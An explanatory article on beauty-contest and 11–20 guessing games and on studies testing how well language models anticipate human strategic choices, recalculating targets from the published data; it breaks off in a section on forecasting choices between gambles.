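# Can language models predict what others will choose in strategic games?

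## Guessing games and what they reveal about a player's expectations

A p-beauty contest is a number-guessing game that economists use to study what people expect of one another. Everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100 at the same time, and whoever comes closest to p times the average wins a fixed prize. Players who tie split the prize. The players know p beforehand, and experimenters often set it at 2/3. The name goes back to John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 likened the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest. Knowing other people's taste, and what they expect from everyone else, helps a reader win such a competition much more than having good taste does.

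A firm that sets its price before seeing its rivals' prices faces the same kind of problem, as does a bidder in a sealed-bid auction. In the past few years, researchers have had language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, play guessing games to test how accurately the models anticipate other players' choices. Interpreting these experiments requires some theory and data on how people play the same games.

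Game theorists solve the contest by elimination. The average cannot exceed 100, so if p = 2/3 the target cannot exceed 66.7, and nobody has a reason to guess higher than that. If everyone sees this, all the guesses are at or below 66.7 and the target cannot exceed 44.4. Another round lowers the ceiling to 29.6, the next to 19.8, and only 0 survives every round. *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) describes what each round requires of a player. A player only has to be rational to discard the numbers above 66.7, but must also believe that the others are rational to discard those between 44.4 and 66.7. The next round requires a belief that the others hold this belief too, and each further round adds another level of belief.

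A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other players do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which every player's choice is a best response to the others'. For p below 1, the contest has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which everybody guesses 0. If the rules allow only whole numbers, there can be others. With p = 2/3, for example, everybody guessing 1 is also an equilibrium. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, split equilibrium into two conditions, that players choose rationally given their beliefs and that those beliefs are correct. A player can meet the first condition but not the second. Somebody who guesses 0 when the average is 35 may have reasoned correctly from their beliefs, but will probably still lose because they were wrong about what the others would guess.

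The game changes when there are only two players, because the lower number then wins for every p below 1. The average lies halfway between the two guesses, and p times the average lies below that, so the target is always closer to the lower guess. A guess of 0 cannot lose, because it beats any positive number and ties with another 0. Game theorists call such a choice weakly dominant, meaning that it does at least as well as any alternative whatever the other player does, and sometimes better. A player can therefore choose 0 without any expectation about what the other player will do.

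### Reasoning in steps

Few people guess 0 in practice, and Nagel proposed that they reason in steps and stop early. This is the idea behind the level-k model. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about others, and the model puts the average level-0 guess at 50, the middle of the range. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and in general

guess at level k = 50 × p^k

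With p = 2/3 the guesses run 33.3, 22.2, 14.8, 9.9 and on towards 0. The number k is the depth of reasoning: how many steps of "what will they do, given what they expect" a choice reflects. (The formula ignores the small pull that a player's own guess exerts on the average. The exact version comes further down.)

A level-k player holds a rather odd belief, namely that everybody else sits exactly one step below. Camerer and colleagues replace it with a milder one. In their cognitive hierarchy a player best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels, in their true relative proportions, and ignores the possibility that anyone thinks as far or further. The shares of the levels in the population follow a Poisson distribution,

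f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. A level-k player knows only the levels from 0 to k − 1, and so takes the share of level h to be

g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)]

Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues (2026), in *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning*, write the resulting guess in the contest as p times the average that the player expects:

s_k = p × [g_k(0) s_0 + g_k(1) s_1 + … + g_k(k − 1) s_(k−1)], with s_0 = 50

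Suppose the average depth is 1.5 and p is 2/3. A level-2 player thinks that everyone else is at level 0 or level 1. The Poisson shares of those two levels are in the ratio 1 to 1.5, so the player expects 40% of the others to be at level 0, guessing 50 on average, and 60% to be at level 1, guessing 33.3. The player therefore expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses two-thirds of that, or 26.7. The simpler level-k model gave 22.2 for a level-2 player.

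The two models differ more at greater depths of reasoning. In the cognitive hierarchy model, level 3 guesses 23.9, level 4 guesses 22.8, and further levels hardly change the guess. It settles near 22.3, which is the best reply to the players actually present because it is two-thirds of their average guess, 33.5 in this example. In the level-k model, guesses instead approach 0 as reasoning deepens. Anyone who thinks the cognitive hierarchy model is closer to the truth should therefore not expect a very capable player to guess 0.

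Camerer and colleagues fitted τ to 24 sets of beauty-contest data and got a median of 1.61. They found that values between 1 and 2 accounted for the results of nearly a hundred games of various kinds, and they suggest 1.5 as a default for games nobody has studied yet.

### What people guess

The standard human benchmark comes from Nagel's sessions with students at the University of Bonn. Groups of 15 to 18 played four rounds for a prize of 20 marks a round, about $13, and after each round the experimenter wrote all the guesses on the blackboard. In the first round with p = 1/2 or 2/3, nobody chose 0 and only 6% guessed below 10. Nearly half of the guesses fell into narrow bands around levels 1 and 2, and no more than a tenth reflected three or more steps of reasoning.

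Many students who stopped after two steps (level 2) played close to optimally, since the best guess given what the others chose was about 13.5 with p = 1/2 and about 25 with p = 2/3. Guesses fell over the four rounds, and in the p = 1/2 sessions more than half of the players dropped below 1. But when each guess is measured from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common depth stayed at two steps throughout, so the students were using newer information without thinking any further ahead.

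Three more sessions, with p = 4/3, helped to settle where players start their reasoning. When p is above 1, a player who starts at 100 and tries to eliminate guesses has none to eliminate. Most guesses were still above 50, with clusters around 66.7 and 88.9, the first two steps when a player starts at 50 and repeatedly multiplies by 4/3.

*One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compared classroom students with readers of three publications that ran the contest in 1997: the *Financial Times*, the Spanish business daily *Expansión* and the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*. Students had five minutes and a small prize, while readers had one to two weeks, and the *Financial Times* offered two business-class return tickets to New York or Chicago.

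| Players | p | Number of players | Average guess | p × average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonn students | 1/2 | 48 | 27.05 | 13.5 |
| Bonn students | 2/3 | 67 | 36.73 | 24.5 |
| *Financial Times* readers | 2/3 | 1,476 | 18.91 | 12.6 |
| *Expansión* readers | 2/3 | 3,696 | 25.47 | 17.0 |
| *Spektrum* readers | 2/3 | 2,728 | 22.08 | 14.7 |

In all three contests the most popular numbers were about 33, about 22 and the equilibrium. About 13% of readers chose the equilibrium, compared with none of the Bonn students and between 20% and 40% of game theorists. With the same p of 2/3, the average guess ranges from 19 to 37 across populations, so any "human average" needs to specify the population. Wording may also matter. The *Financial Times* explained the rules with an example in which 20 was the winning number, which could have lowered its readers' guesses.

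Nagel and colleagues drew 50 comments at random from *Spektrum* readers who had worked out the equilibrium. Of these readers, 21 guessed between 0 and 1. The other 29 allowed for less thorough competitors and guessed higher, but mostly not high enough. The average guess of all 50 was 6, and the winning number was 14.7. This is over-rational prediction in people, meaning they expected others to reason more steps, or to choose closer to equilibrium, than the others did.

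Another 21 *Spektrum* readers reported that they had first run a trial contest with friends, relatives or a school class. Half of them guessed between 12 and 17, the range that contained the winning numbers of all three contests, compared with only 14% of all *Spektrum* entrants. One man ran his trial on the internet with 150 participants. The winning number there was 14.81, and he very nearly won the magazine's contest with a guess of 14.2. Sampling other people's behaviour helped these entrants more than solving the game helped the readers who found the equilibrium, although people who run a trial may also be more careful players to begin with.

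Grosskopf and Nagel (2007), in *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?*, point out that data from larger groups cannot show whether a shallow guess reflects a player's limited reasoning or their expectations about others. A player who can think only three steps ahead makes the same guess as a player of unlimited ability who expects everyone else to stop at two. The two-player game separates these explanations because expectations about the other player should not matter there. Of 132 first-year students who began with the two-player game, 13 chose 0 and 28 chose numbers above 50.

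Experts do better than students, but *The two-person beauty contest* (Grosskopf and Nagel, 2008) found that even in a sophisticated group most players did not choose 0. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025), which uses this experiment as one of its benchmarks for language models, reports that 10% of the students chose 0, compared with 37% of the professionals, who were audience members at academic conferences on economics and the psychology of decisions. The average guess in pairs was 36 for students and 22 for professionals. In groups of 18, it was 29 and 19. The students guessed higher in pairs than in groups, even though 0 cannot lose in a pair and usually loses in a group.

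Grosskopf and Nagel conclude from these results that limits on people's own reasoning explain most positive guesses, and that doubts about others explain few. One of their treatments gives only ambiguous evidence of such doubts. Pairs who saw each other's numbers after every round mostly learned to choose 0, with 25 of 34 players doing so by the tenth round, and most of these players raised their guesses when they moved to a larger group. They may have understood the two-player game but doubted that a larger group would play 0. However, players who took the games in the opposite order also raised their guesses when they moved to pairs, where a higher number can never help.

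Theorists have since built this distinction into their models. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021) describes an approach in which a player weighs the effort of one more step of reasoning against the possible gain. The player's belief about how deeply the opponent reasons is a separate quantity. Ebrahimi and colleagues add a source of error distinct from both. A player who sees only part of the field, such as the nearest places on a leaderboard, can reason well from a sample that does not represent the rest of the field.

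### The 11–20 game

Guesses in the beauty contest are an awkward measure of depth of reasoning. A low number may come from step-by-step replies, from elimination, or from having read that the answer is 0. The best reply is also sensitive to small changes in what a player believes about the others. It is 22.2 if everyone else is at level 1, but 26.7 if two in five of them are at level 0. Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed a game to avoid these problems. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives it. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 more.

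The natural starting point is 20, the largest sum on offer. The best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on, so a request's distance from 20 gives the player's depth of reasoning. Players don't have to multiply anything, and their beliefs need only be roughly right. A player who thinks the other will ask for 19 or 20 does better with 18 than with 19 if the chance of 19 exceeds 52.5%. Undercutting takes nothing away from the other player, so a kind player has no reason to avoid it. There is also no single number that a well-read player could give from memory as the solution.

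The equilibrium is instead a set of probabilities, and it takes a few lines to find. In equilibrium every request that players actually use must earn the same on average, and asking for 20 earns 20. (Nobody can ask for 21, so a request for 20 never collects the bonus.) Asking for 19 earns 19 plus 20 times the chance that the other player asks for 20; for this to equal 20, that chance must be 5%. The same calculation puts 10% on 19, 15% on 18, 20% on 17 and 25% on 16. The remaining 25% goes to 15, and lower requests earn too little to be worth making. Here is that equilibrium beside the choices of 108 economics undergraduates at Tel Aviv University who had not studied game theory:

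| Request | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Students (%) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |

Three-quarters of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19, which correspond to depths of three, two and one. Someone who knew this distribution would have asked for 17 and averaged 17 + 20 × 0.30 = 23 shekels. A player who expected the students to reason further and asked for 15 would have averaged 16.2.

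Arad and Rubinstein also had the students write down their reasons afterwards. Almost all of those who asked for 17 to 19 described level-k steps. None of those who asked for 15 or less described the five or more steps that such a request would imply, and many said they had guessed, so a very low request is poor evidence of deep thought. Lindner and Sutter repeated the experiment in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game* and found the same limited depth. Players under time pressure came closer to equilibrium, but this was possibly a coincidence, since time pressure is unlikely to make people reason more.

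Even with the cleaner design, a request for 17 shows that the player took three steps of reasoning, but we cannot tell whether they were unable to take a fourth or expected the other player to stop at two.

### Playing, forecasting and imitating

An experimenter can use the same game to set three tasks with different right answers: playing to win, forecasting what the others will choose, and imitating a given person's answer. For the Bonn students with p = 2/3, a perfect forecast of the average is 36.7, and a good player guesses about 24. Someone imitating one student after another should sometimes answer 33, sometimes 22, and occasionally a number above 67, as a tenth of the students did. A player who always guesses 24 may be excellent at the game but would imitate the class poorly.

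For play there is an exact yardstick. Let the n − 1 other players have an average of m, and let x be the player's own guess. The average of all n numbers is ((n − 1)m + x)/n, and the guess hits the target when

x = p × ((n − 1)m + x)/n

Multiplying by n and collecting the terms in x gives x(n − p) = p(n − 1)m, and so

x = p(n − 1)m / (n − p)

If the other players in a group of n guess m on average, the guess that hits the target is p(n − 1)m / (n − p). With n = 17, p = 2/3 and m = 36.73, this is 24.0. The cruder estimate p × m gives 24.5, and the difference vanishes as the group grows. When p is below 1, p(n − 1) is smaller than n − p, so the guess that hits the target is always below the others' average.

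A good player should therefore guess below the human average, so a low guess does not by itself show that the player overestimates how rational the others are. The guess should be compared with the target. Working backwards through the formula also gives the forecast that would justify a guess. In the same group of 17, a guess of 22 fits an expected average of 33.7, which is fairly close to the truth, while a guess of 10 fits an expected average of 15.3, which is far too low. This inference assumes that the player responded correctly to the forecast. A player with an accurate forecast and faulty arithmetic could also guess 10, so it helps to ask for the forecast separately.

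A player can also win without hitting the target, because the prize goes to whoever is closest. In small groups, this can allow a wide range of guesses to win. Suppose p is 2/3 and a player faces two others, who guess 10 and 90. The formula gives 28.6, but any guess between 10 and 62 wins, while 0 loses to the player at 10. With two players, the formula is no guide to good play. Against an opponent expected to guess 36, it gives 18, which loses if the opponent guesses 12 instead. A guess of 0 cannot lose in a two-player game, whatever the opponent does, so it is no evidence of what the player expected.

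In a large contest, a player can predict the average accurately and still lose. Two-thirds of the average in *Expansión*'s contest was 16.98, and the winner guessed 16.99. A reader who guessed 17.5 because they expected an average of 26.25 would have lost despite predicting the average guess of 3,696 people to within one point.

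## How models play number-guessing games against people

Alekseenko and colleagues had five language models play sixteen versions of the beauty contest, each copied from an experiment with people. Two versions repeat Nagel's games with p = 1/2 and p = 2/3, and four repeat Grosskopf and Nagel's games with students and conference audiences, in pairs and in groups of 18. Three come from Duffy and Nagel, who set the target at half the mean, half the median or half the highest number. Four come from Brañas-Garza and colleagues, who studied people with high and low scores on the cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people stop to check an intuitive answer. The last three come from Castagnetti and colleagues and have players who are angry, sad or neither.

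The researchers asked each model to choose a whole number and explain its choice. They described its opponents in a phrase, for example as undergraduate students of various faculties, but no people took part this time. Each model answered every version 50 times, in a new conversation each time, with no feedback and no mention of a prize.

The study has two versions that tested different models, so their numbers are easy to mix up. An early preprint tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The researchers later replaced the last three with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick. *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026) lists these newer models in its account of the article, which Alekseenko and colleagues published in the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization*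 in 2025.

The change matters most for Llama, whose average guess in Nagel's game with p = 1/2 was 42.14 in the early preprint and 2.00 in the journal version. Model size probably explains much of the difference. The researchers also tested Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Dolan reports that the small models' guesses often matched or exceeded human averages, while the largest model's guesses were much closer to 0.

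### Adjusting to the opponents

Most of the models changed their guesses sensibly when the description of the opponents changed. These are the average guesses of the early preprint's models in seven of the games:

| Opponents | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High reflection scores (24 players, p = 2/3) | 2.5 | 6.7 | 14.5 | 9.5 | 38.5 |
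| Low reflection scores (24 players, p = 2/3) | 18.9 | 41.9 | 24.2 | 28.9 | 41.1 |
| Angry (3 players, p = 0.7) | 24.1 | 46.7 | 33.2 | 32.0 | 38.4 |
| Sad (3 players, p = 0.7) | 25.9 | 23.1 | 21.2 | 31.0 | 38.4 |
| Neither angry nor sad (3 players, p = 0.7) | 7.2 | 18.8 | 21.7 | 22.2 | 37.0 |
| Students (2 players, p = 2/3) | 25.5 | 25.5 | 21.3 | 24.1 | 44.7 |
| Conference audience (2 players, p = 2/3) | 10.4 | 14.2 | 10.3 | 15.4 | 45.5 |

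In the human experiments, people with low reflection scores guessed higher than people with high scores, and angry people guessed higher than calm ones. Every model except Llama guessed clearly higher against low-scoring opponents and against angry ones. Sadness made no significant difference to people's guesses, but against sad opponents Gemini's average rose from 7.2 to 25.9 and GPT-4o's from 22.2 to 31.0. These two models seem to have applied the plausible general idea that emotion clouds judgement to a case where it doesn't hold.

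In the games taken from Duffy and Nagel, people guessed about the same whether the target was half the mean or half the median. But Gemini's average guess rose from 9.1 with the mean to 26.9 with the median, and GPT-4o's rose from 15.7 to 23.4.

Both people and models guessed significantly higher when the target was half the highest number than when it was half the mean. All the models but Llama averaged between 24 and 33, up from between 9 and 17. These guesses may still have been too low. A tenth of Nagel's students guessed above 67 in the standard game with p = 2/3. If each of 15 opponents has a one-in-ten chance of doing so, there is a 79% chance that at least one does, which puts the target above 33. A player in this game has to predict the highest guess, so an accurate forecast of the average is little help.

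### Comparing the guesses with the targets

Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models tend to treat their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do. Human players mostly guess too high, so even a model that predicted its opponents perfectly would guess lower than most people do and fit this conclusion.

HSE University makes a stronger claim in its press release *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*. It says that models assume people are more logical than they are, whether the opponents are first-year students or experienced scientists, and lose because they play "too smart". If this is right, the models' guesses should fall below the targets.

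The researchers compared the models with the human averages but did not calculate targets. The targets below are a new calculation from their published averages, using the formula p(n − 1)m/(n − p) with n = 18. The guesses again come from the models in the early preprint.

| Opponents | p | Human average | Target | Gemini | Claude | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
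| Nagel's students | 1/2 | 27.05 | 13.1 | 13.4 | 10.3 | 14.7 | 16.9 | 42.1 |
| Nagel's students | 2/3 | 36.73 | 24.0 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 18.0 | 21.2 | 35.7 |
| First-year students | 2/3 | 29.31 | 19.2 | 13.5 | 22.8 | 22.6 | 23.7 | 41.8 |
| Game theorists | 2/3 | 18.98 | 12.4 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 37.8 |

Llama always guessed too high, by 12 to 29 points, so it clearly did not overestimate anyone's reasoning. In Nagel's game with p = 1/2, the other four models were within four points of the target, and three of them were slightly above it. In Nagel's game with p = 2/3, all four guessed too low, although GPT-4o missed by only three points. Against the first-year students, Claude and both GPT models guessed about four points too high, so they expected less reasoning than the students showed. Against the game theorists, all four guessed 5 to 10 points too low.

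GPT-4o's guess against the first-year students fits an expected average of 36, but the actual average was 29. Its guess against the game theorists fits an expected average of 9, but the actual average was 19. The model therefore underestimated how strategically the students would play and overestimated how strategically the game theorists would.

Claude and GPT-4o mini made the same two errors, so these models are better described as exaggerating the difference between first-year students and game theorists. The target falls by 6.8 points from the students to the game theorists, while the four models' guesses fall by 11 to 19 points. The guesses seem not to account for the many game theorists who do not choose 0, often because they expect others not to.

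The newer models in the journal version also give mixed results. With p = 2/3 against Nagel's students, the five models' averages range from 2.80 to 22.24, all below the target of 24.0. With p = 1/2, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 12.72, close to the target of 13.1, while Llama averaged 2.00, which would be on target if opponents averaged about 4. Against the first-year students, four of the five models guessed above the target. Against the game theorists, three guessed above it and two below, so not all of the newer models share the early models' tendency to overestimate experts' guesses.

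Small differences from a target do not mean much here, because Nagel's students and the first-year students played almost the same game and their averages still differ by more than seven points. A model that guessed 21 or 22 against any group of students would be close to both targets, and descriptions like those in the prompts are too brief for it to work out which group would guess higher.

An average can also be accurate when the individual guesses are not. Gemini's guesses with p = 1/2 averaged 13.4, but their standard deviation was 19.5. Since no guess can be below 0, a few must have been very high, and many were probably near 0. Gemini mentioned the Nash equilibrium in about a third of its explanations across all the games, more often than any other model, which would fit it choosing 0 in some conversations and much higher numbers in others. Claude's guesses in the same game had a standard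 deviation of 3.1. Their average was further from the target than Gemini's, but the individual guesses were probably more useful.

Nor do these averages show that the models lose. The opponents existed only as a description, so there were no wins or losses to count. Winning a group of 18 requires the closest guess, and how often a model manages that depends on the spread of its guesses and of everyone else's. (BehaviorBench, a later benchmark, does report win rates for newer models.)

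### Opponents with the same skills

A larger problem is that a model can interpret one of the prompt's instructions in at least three ways. After describing the opponents, the researchers placed the model in the same group and added that "you possess the same skills, knowledge, level of intelligence, education, etc." They did this to match the original experiments, where students played against fellow students.

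A model can play to win and aim for the target, or it can imitate one of the people described and guess near the human average. It can also assume that its opponents reason exactly as it does. In that case, a model that follows the elimination argument all the way to 0 should expect everyone else to choose 0 too. On this reading, a guess of 0 follows from the instruction and is not evidence of what the model believes about real students.

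Some of Claude's answers look much more like imitations of a certain type of player than attempts to win. In one explanation, Claude wrote as a person with a low reflection score who tends to trust a first instinct, and chose 35. In another, it wrote as a player with a high score, worked through three levels of reasoning and chose 14. Its average guess of 41.9 in the game with low scorers is hard to justify as an attempt to win. If the other 23 players guessed at random and averaged 50, the target would be 32.9. For 41.9 to hit the target, the others would have to average 64, which is higher than any of the human averages above. For Claude's 46.7 to hit the target in the game with angry players, the other two would have to average 77.

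The two press accounts of the study differ on what the task was, though both descriptions fit the prompt. HSE University says the models played against students, scientists and angry people, while Dolan says the models acted as people with high or low reflection scores and were themselves prompted to feel anger.

The claim about excessive rationality depends on which task the models were doing. If they were imitating people, the four larger models in the early preprint guessed 6 to 27 points too low in all four group games with published averages. If they were playing to win, their guesses were sometimes too low, sometimes too high and sometimes about right.

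How the models respond to descriptions of their opponents is ambiguous for the same reason. A model that guesses lower against game theorists might have formed a view of its opponents, or it might be playing the part of a game theorist. Either way, Claude and both GPT models exaggerate the gap between novices and experts. Their guesses fall by at least 15 points between the two groups, while the human average falls by 10.3.

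### A game that requires no prediction

In the two-player games, 0 is the safe choice, but the models' average choices ranged from 21 to 45 against a student and from 10 to 46 against a member of a conference audience. In its explanation for one of the student games, GPT-4o described the steps towards 0 but rejected them because first-year students would probably choose numbers between 20 and 30. It chose 22, which loses to an opponent who picks 20 or 21. Its forecast was reasonable, but the game did not require one, and 22 was not the correct response to it.

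Four of the five models also guessed higher against one student than against seventeen. The best guess is lower against one student (0) than against seventeen (about 19), though Alekseenko and colleagues call the models' pattern consistent with economic intuition. Grosskopf and Nagel's students made the same mistake as the models.

The newer models in the journal version did not solve the problem either. Dolan reports that the researchers searched the models' explanations and found none that correctly described the dominant strategy. The researchers told Dolan that even the most advanced models had failed, but this was true only of the models they tested, and an older model from a different family did much better.

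That result comes from *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025). The paper compared three standard models with three reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from September 2024, played the two-player contest almost exactly as a fully rational player would. The other five did not, although all six had correctly answered the researchers' questions about the rules and could name a winning number once they knew the opponent's choice.

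### Depth of reasoning in three games

Kader and Lee wanted to know how many steps of reasoning a language model takes and whether that number depends on the game. They collected 100 answers from each model in the beauty contest and the 11–20 game, and 100 sets of answers in a guessing game designed by Costa-Gomes and Crawford. They fitted the cognitive hierarchy model to the answers to estimate τ, the average number of steps.

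In Costa-Gomes and Crawford's game, two players have different ranges and multipliers, and each earns more the closer their guess is to their own multiplier times the other's guess. Suppose one player chooses between 100 and 900 with a multiplier of 0.5, and the other chooses between 100 and 500 with a multiplier of 1.5. Level-0 players guess the middle of their ranges on average, which is 500 and 300. At level 1, the first player guesses half of 300, or 150. The second player's target is 750, which is above their limit, so they guess 500. The first player's level-2 guess is therefore half of 500, or 250. Their guesses at levels 3 and 4 are 112.5 and 187.5, and at higher levels they eventually reach the equilibrium guess of 100.

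Because the guesses zigzag, a player can't appear to reason deeply just by choosing a low number, which makes the game a useful check on the beauty contest. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash got nearly all of the preliminary questions about best responses wrong, so Kader and Lee left them out of this game. The estimates of τ for all three games, with two versions of the beauty contest, are as follows:

| Player | Beauty contest, 11 players | Beauty contest, 2 players | Costa-Gomes and Crawford's game | 11–20 game |
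|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.87 | – | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 1.17 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | – | 0.00 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 4.42 | 7.09 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking (reasoning) | 4.00 | 2.33 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2.46 | 1.86 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

The reasoning models usually took more steps than the standard ones, but whether models took more steps than people depended on the game. Every model took more steps than people in the beauty contest with 11 players, and fewer in the 11–20 game. In Costa-Gomes and Crawford's game, people took more steps than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking but fewer than o1-preview.

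Kader and Lee's estimation also counts a guess as step 0 if it is not close to a number the theory predicts. Many human guesses fall between those numbers, so a τ of 0.00 does not mean that Nagel's students chose at random. Camerer and colleagues' median τ for beauty contests was 1.61, and Kader and Lee's human estimates for other versions of the contest, which come from different groups of people, go up to 3.01. The model estimates can be imprecise too. For Claude Sonnet 4 with 11 players, the confidence interval runs from 0 to 4.23.

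Reasoning through more steps does not necessarily make a better player. Kader and Lee write that the reasoning models often exceed human performance, by which they mean that the models' choices reflect deeper reasoning. Against Nagel's students with p = 2/3, the best guess was about 24, which is between level 1 and level 2, so a level-4 guess of 9.9 would usually lose. Kader and Lee acknowledge in a footnote that deeper reasoning does not always improve results, though it does in the two-player contest.

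Kader and Lee's prompt also mixes playing the game with imitating a person. It opens by telling the model to "act as a human decision maker" and to give the responses it likes most, then describes the opponents as human decision makers too. A model that closely followed the first instruction would try to give a typical human answer, and Kader and Lee would score it as a poor reasoner.

### Why models looked unsophisticated in the 11–20 game

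*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) had already reported shallow choices in the 11–20 game with earlier models. Between February and April 2024, the researchers ran the game 1,000 times with each of eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus and several sizes of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The more advanced models mostly chose 19 (one step of reasoning) or 20 (none), while GPT-3.5's choices were spread across the whole range. Arad and Rubinstein's students most often chose 17.

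Some of the models misunderstood the rules. In their explanations, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet sometimes assumed that the bonus goes to a player who asks for one shekel more than the other player. GPT-3.5 often chose 12, 15 or 16, treating these as the highest amounts that guaranteed a profit. When a model misunderstands the rules, its request, whether high or low, is not evidence of how deeply it reasons.

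Other explanations concerned motives. Claude 3 Opus said high requests were fair because they would let the other player earn more. GPT-4 attributed its request of 19 to an aversion to losses. A second version of the game let Gao and colleagues check this explanation. In it, 20 still pays 20 shekels but every lower request pays 17, so asking for 18 instead of 19 costs nothing. GPT-4's requests did not change, which casts doubt on its explanation. Kader and Lee later ran this version too, and the estimated depth of Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 0.00 to 1.64. The money lost by undercutting may therefore have limited that model more than an inability to take another step.

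Gao and colleagues concluded that researchers should not assume that models can stand in for human subjects. They tried several ways to bring the models closer to the human distribution. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did little for the larger models, and giving the models a few worked examples mostly led them to copy the examples' numbers. Assigning the models the demographic characteristics of 143 real participants did not help either. Giving GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 access to Arad and Rubinstein's paper brought the distributions closer, but the only model to match the human data statistically was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on a reconstruction of the 108 students' answers.

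This is good evidence against using those models as substitutes for people, but much weaker evidence that they played badly. The basic prompt asked the model to play, by saying how much money it would request, and a player who requested 17 every time would also fail to match the human distribution. We can use Arad and Rubinstein's published percentages to calculate what the models' requests would have earned against the students. A request of 20 earns 20 shekels, and a request of 19 earns 20.2 on average. The students would have averaged 20.3 against one another, because some of them undercut too far. The models missed the 23 shekels they could have averaged by requesting 17, but they would have earned about as much as the average student.

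### How the studies reach opposite findings

The choice of game accounts for a large part of the disagreement. GPT-4 appears to reason more deeply than people in Kader and Lee's beauty contest but less deeply in their 11–20 game, even though the researchers and the style of prompt are the same. The reversal also occurs with o1-preview, so it isn't limited to weaker models.

One likely reason is that a model appears to take many steps of reasoning if it drifts towards 0, the best-known answer to the beauty contest, but none if it stays near 20, the obvious and safe answer in the 11–20 game. Gao and colleagues found that their models could usually reproduce the instructions of the beauty contest from memory, but almost never those of the 11–20 game. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) suggests more generally that models retrieve the textbook solutions of famous games from their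 training data and behave less predictably in unfamiliar ones. If this explanation is right, neither game cleanly measures how rational a model expects people to be.

Kader and Lee's results with p = 4/3 fit the same pattern. With this multiplier, reasoning should raise guesses from 50 towards 100, but five of the six models had an estimated reasoning depth of 0, and o1-preview's was only 0.95. Kader and Lee suspect that the models had mostly seen versions of the game in which reasoning lowers the guesses.

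Model generation matters as well. In Nagel's p = 1/2 game, a small Llama model averaged 42, far above the target, while a much larger and newer one averaged 2, far below it. All of the models in these studies date from between 2023 and mid-2025, so the results can't establish how well current models anticipate people.

Small changes in wording had effects about as large as the differences between models. Kader and Lee ran one version of the beauty contest without saying how many people were playing. This should hardly affect a guess, since group size barely changes the target once there are more than a few players. Yet GPT-4's estimated depth of reasoning fell from 2.39 to 0.83 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 2.87 to 1.26. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 reasoned less deeply in Chinese than in English. GPT-3.5 moved towards moderate depths in Chinese, and towards very deep reasoning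 when the prompt gave it the role of a human or a rational player. Estimates of how much rationality a model expects from people can therefore change considerably with the prompt, even when the rules and the opponents stay the same.

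## How accurately models forecast human choices

A model's guess in the beauty contest depends on its forecast of the other players' guesses, its arithmetic and its reading of the prompt, so a bad guess could come from an error in any of the three. Researchers can test the forecast separately by asking a model to predict choices that people have already made. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) did this with gambles in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*.

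Researchers used 9,831 problems from a public dataset in which at least 15 people had chosen between two gambles, such as a certain $5 and a 50% chance of $10. They asked five models from 2024 to predict what one person would choose. They also asked four of the models to predict the percentage of people who would choose each gamble, and to make the choice themselves.

The rational benchmark was the gamble with the higher expected value, meaning its average payoff over many repetitions. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with this benchmark (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. The published errors imply that GPT-4o predicted the higher-value gamble in about 97% of the problems, while most people chose it in about 74%. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices was 0.61.

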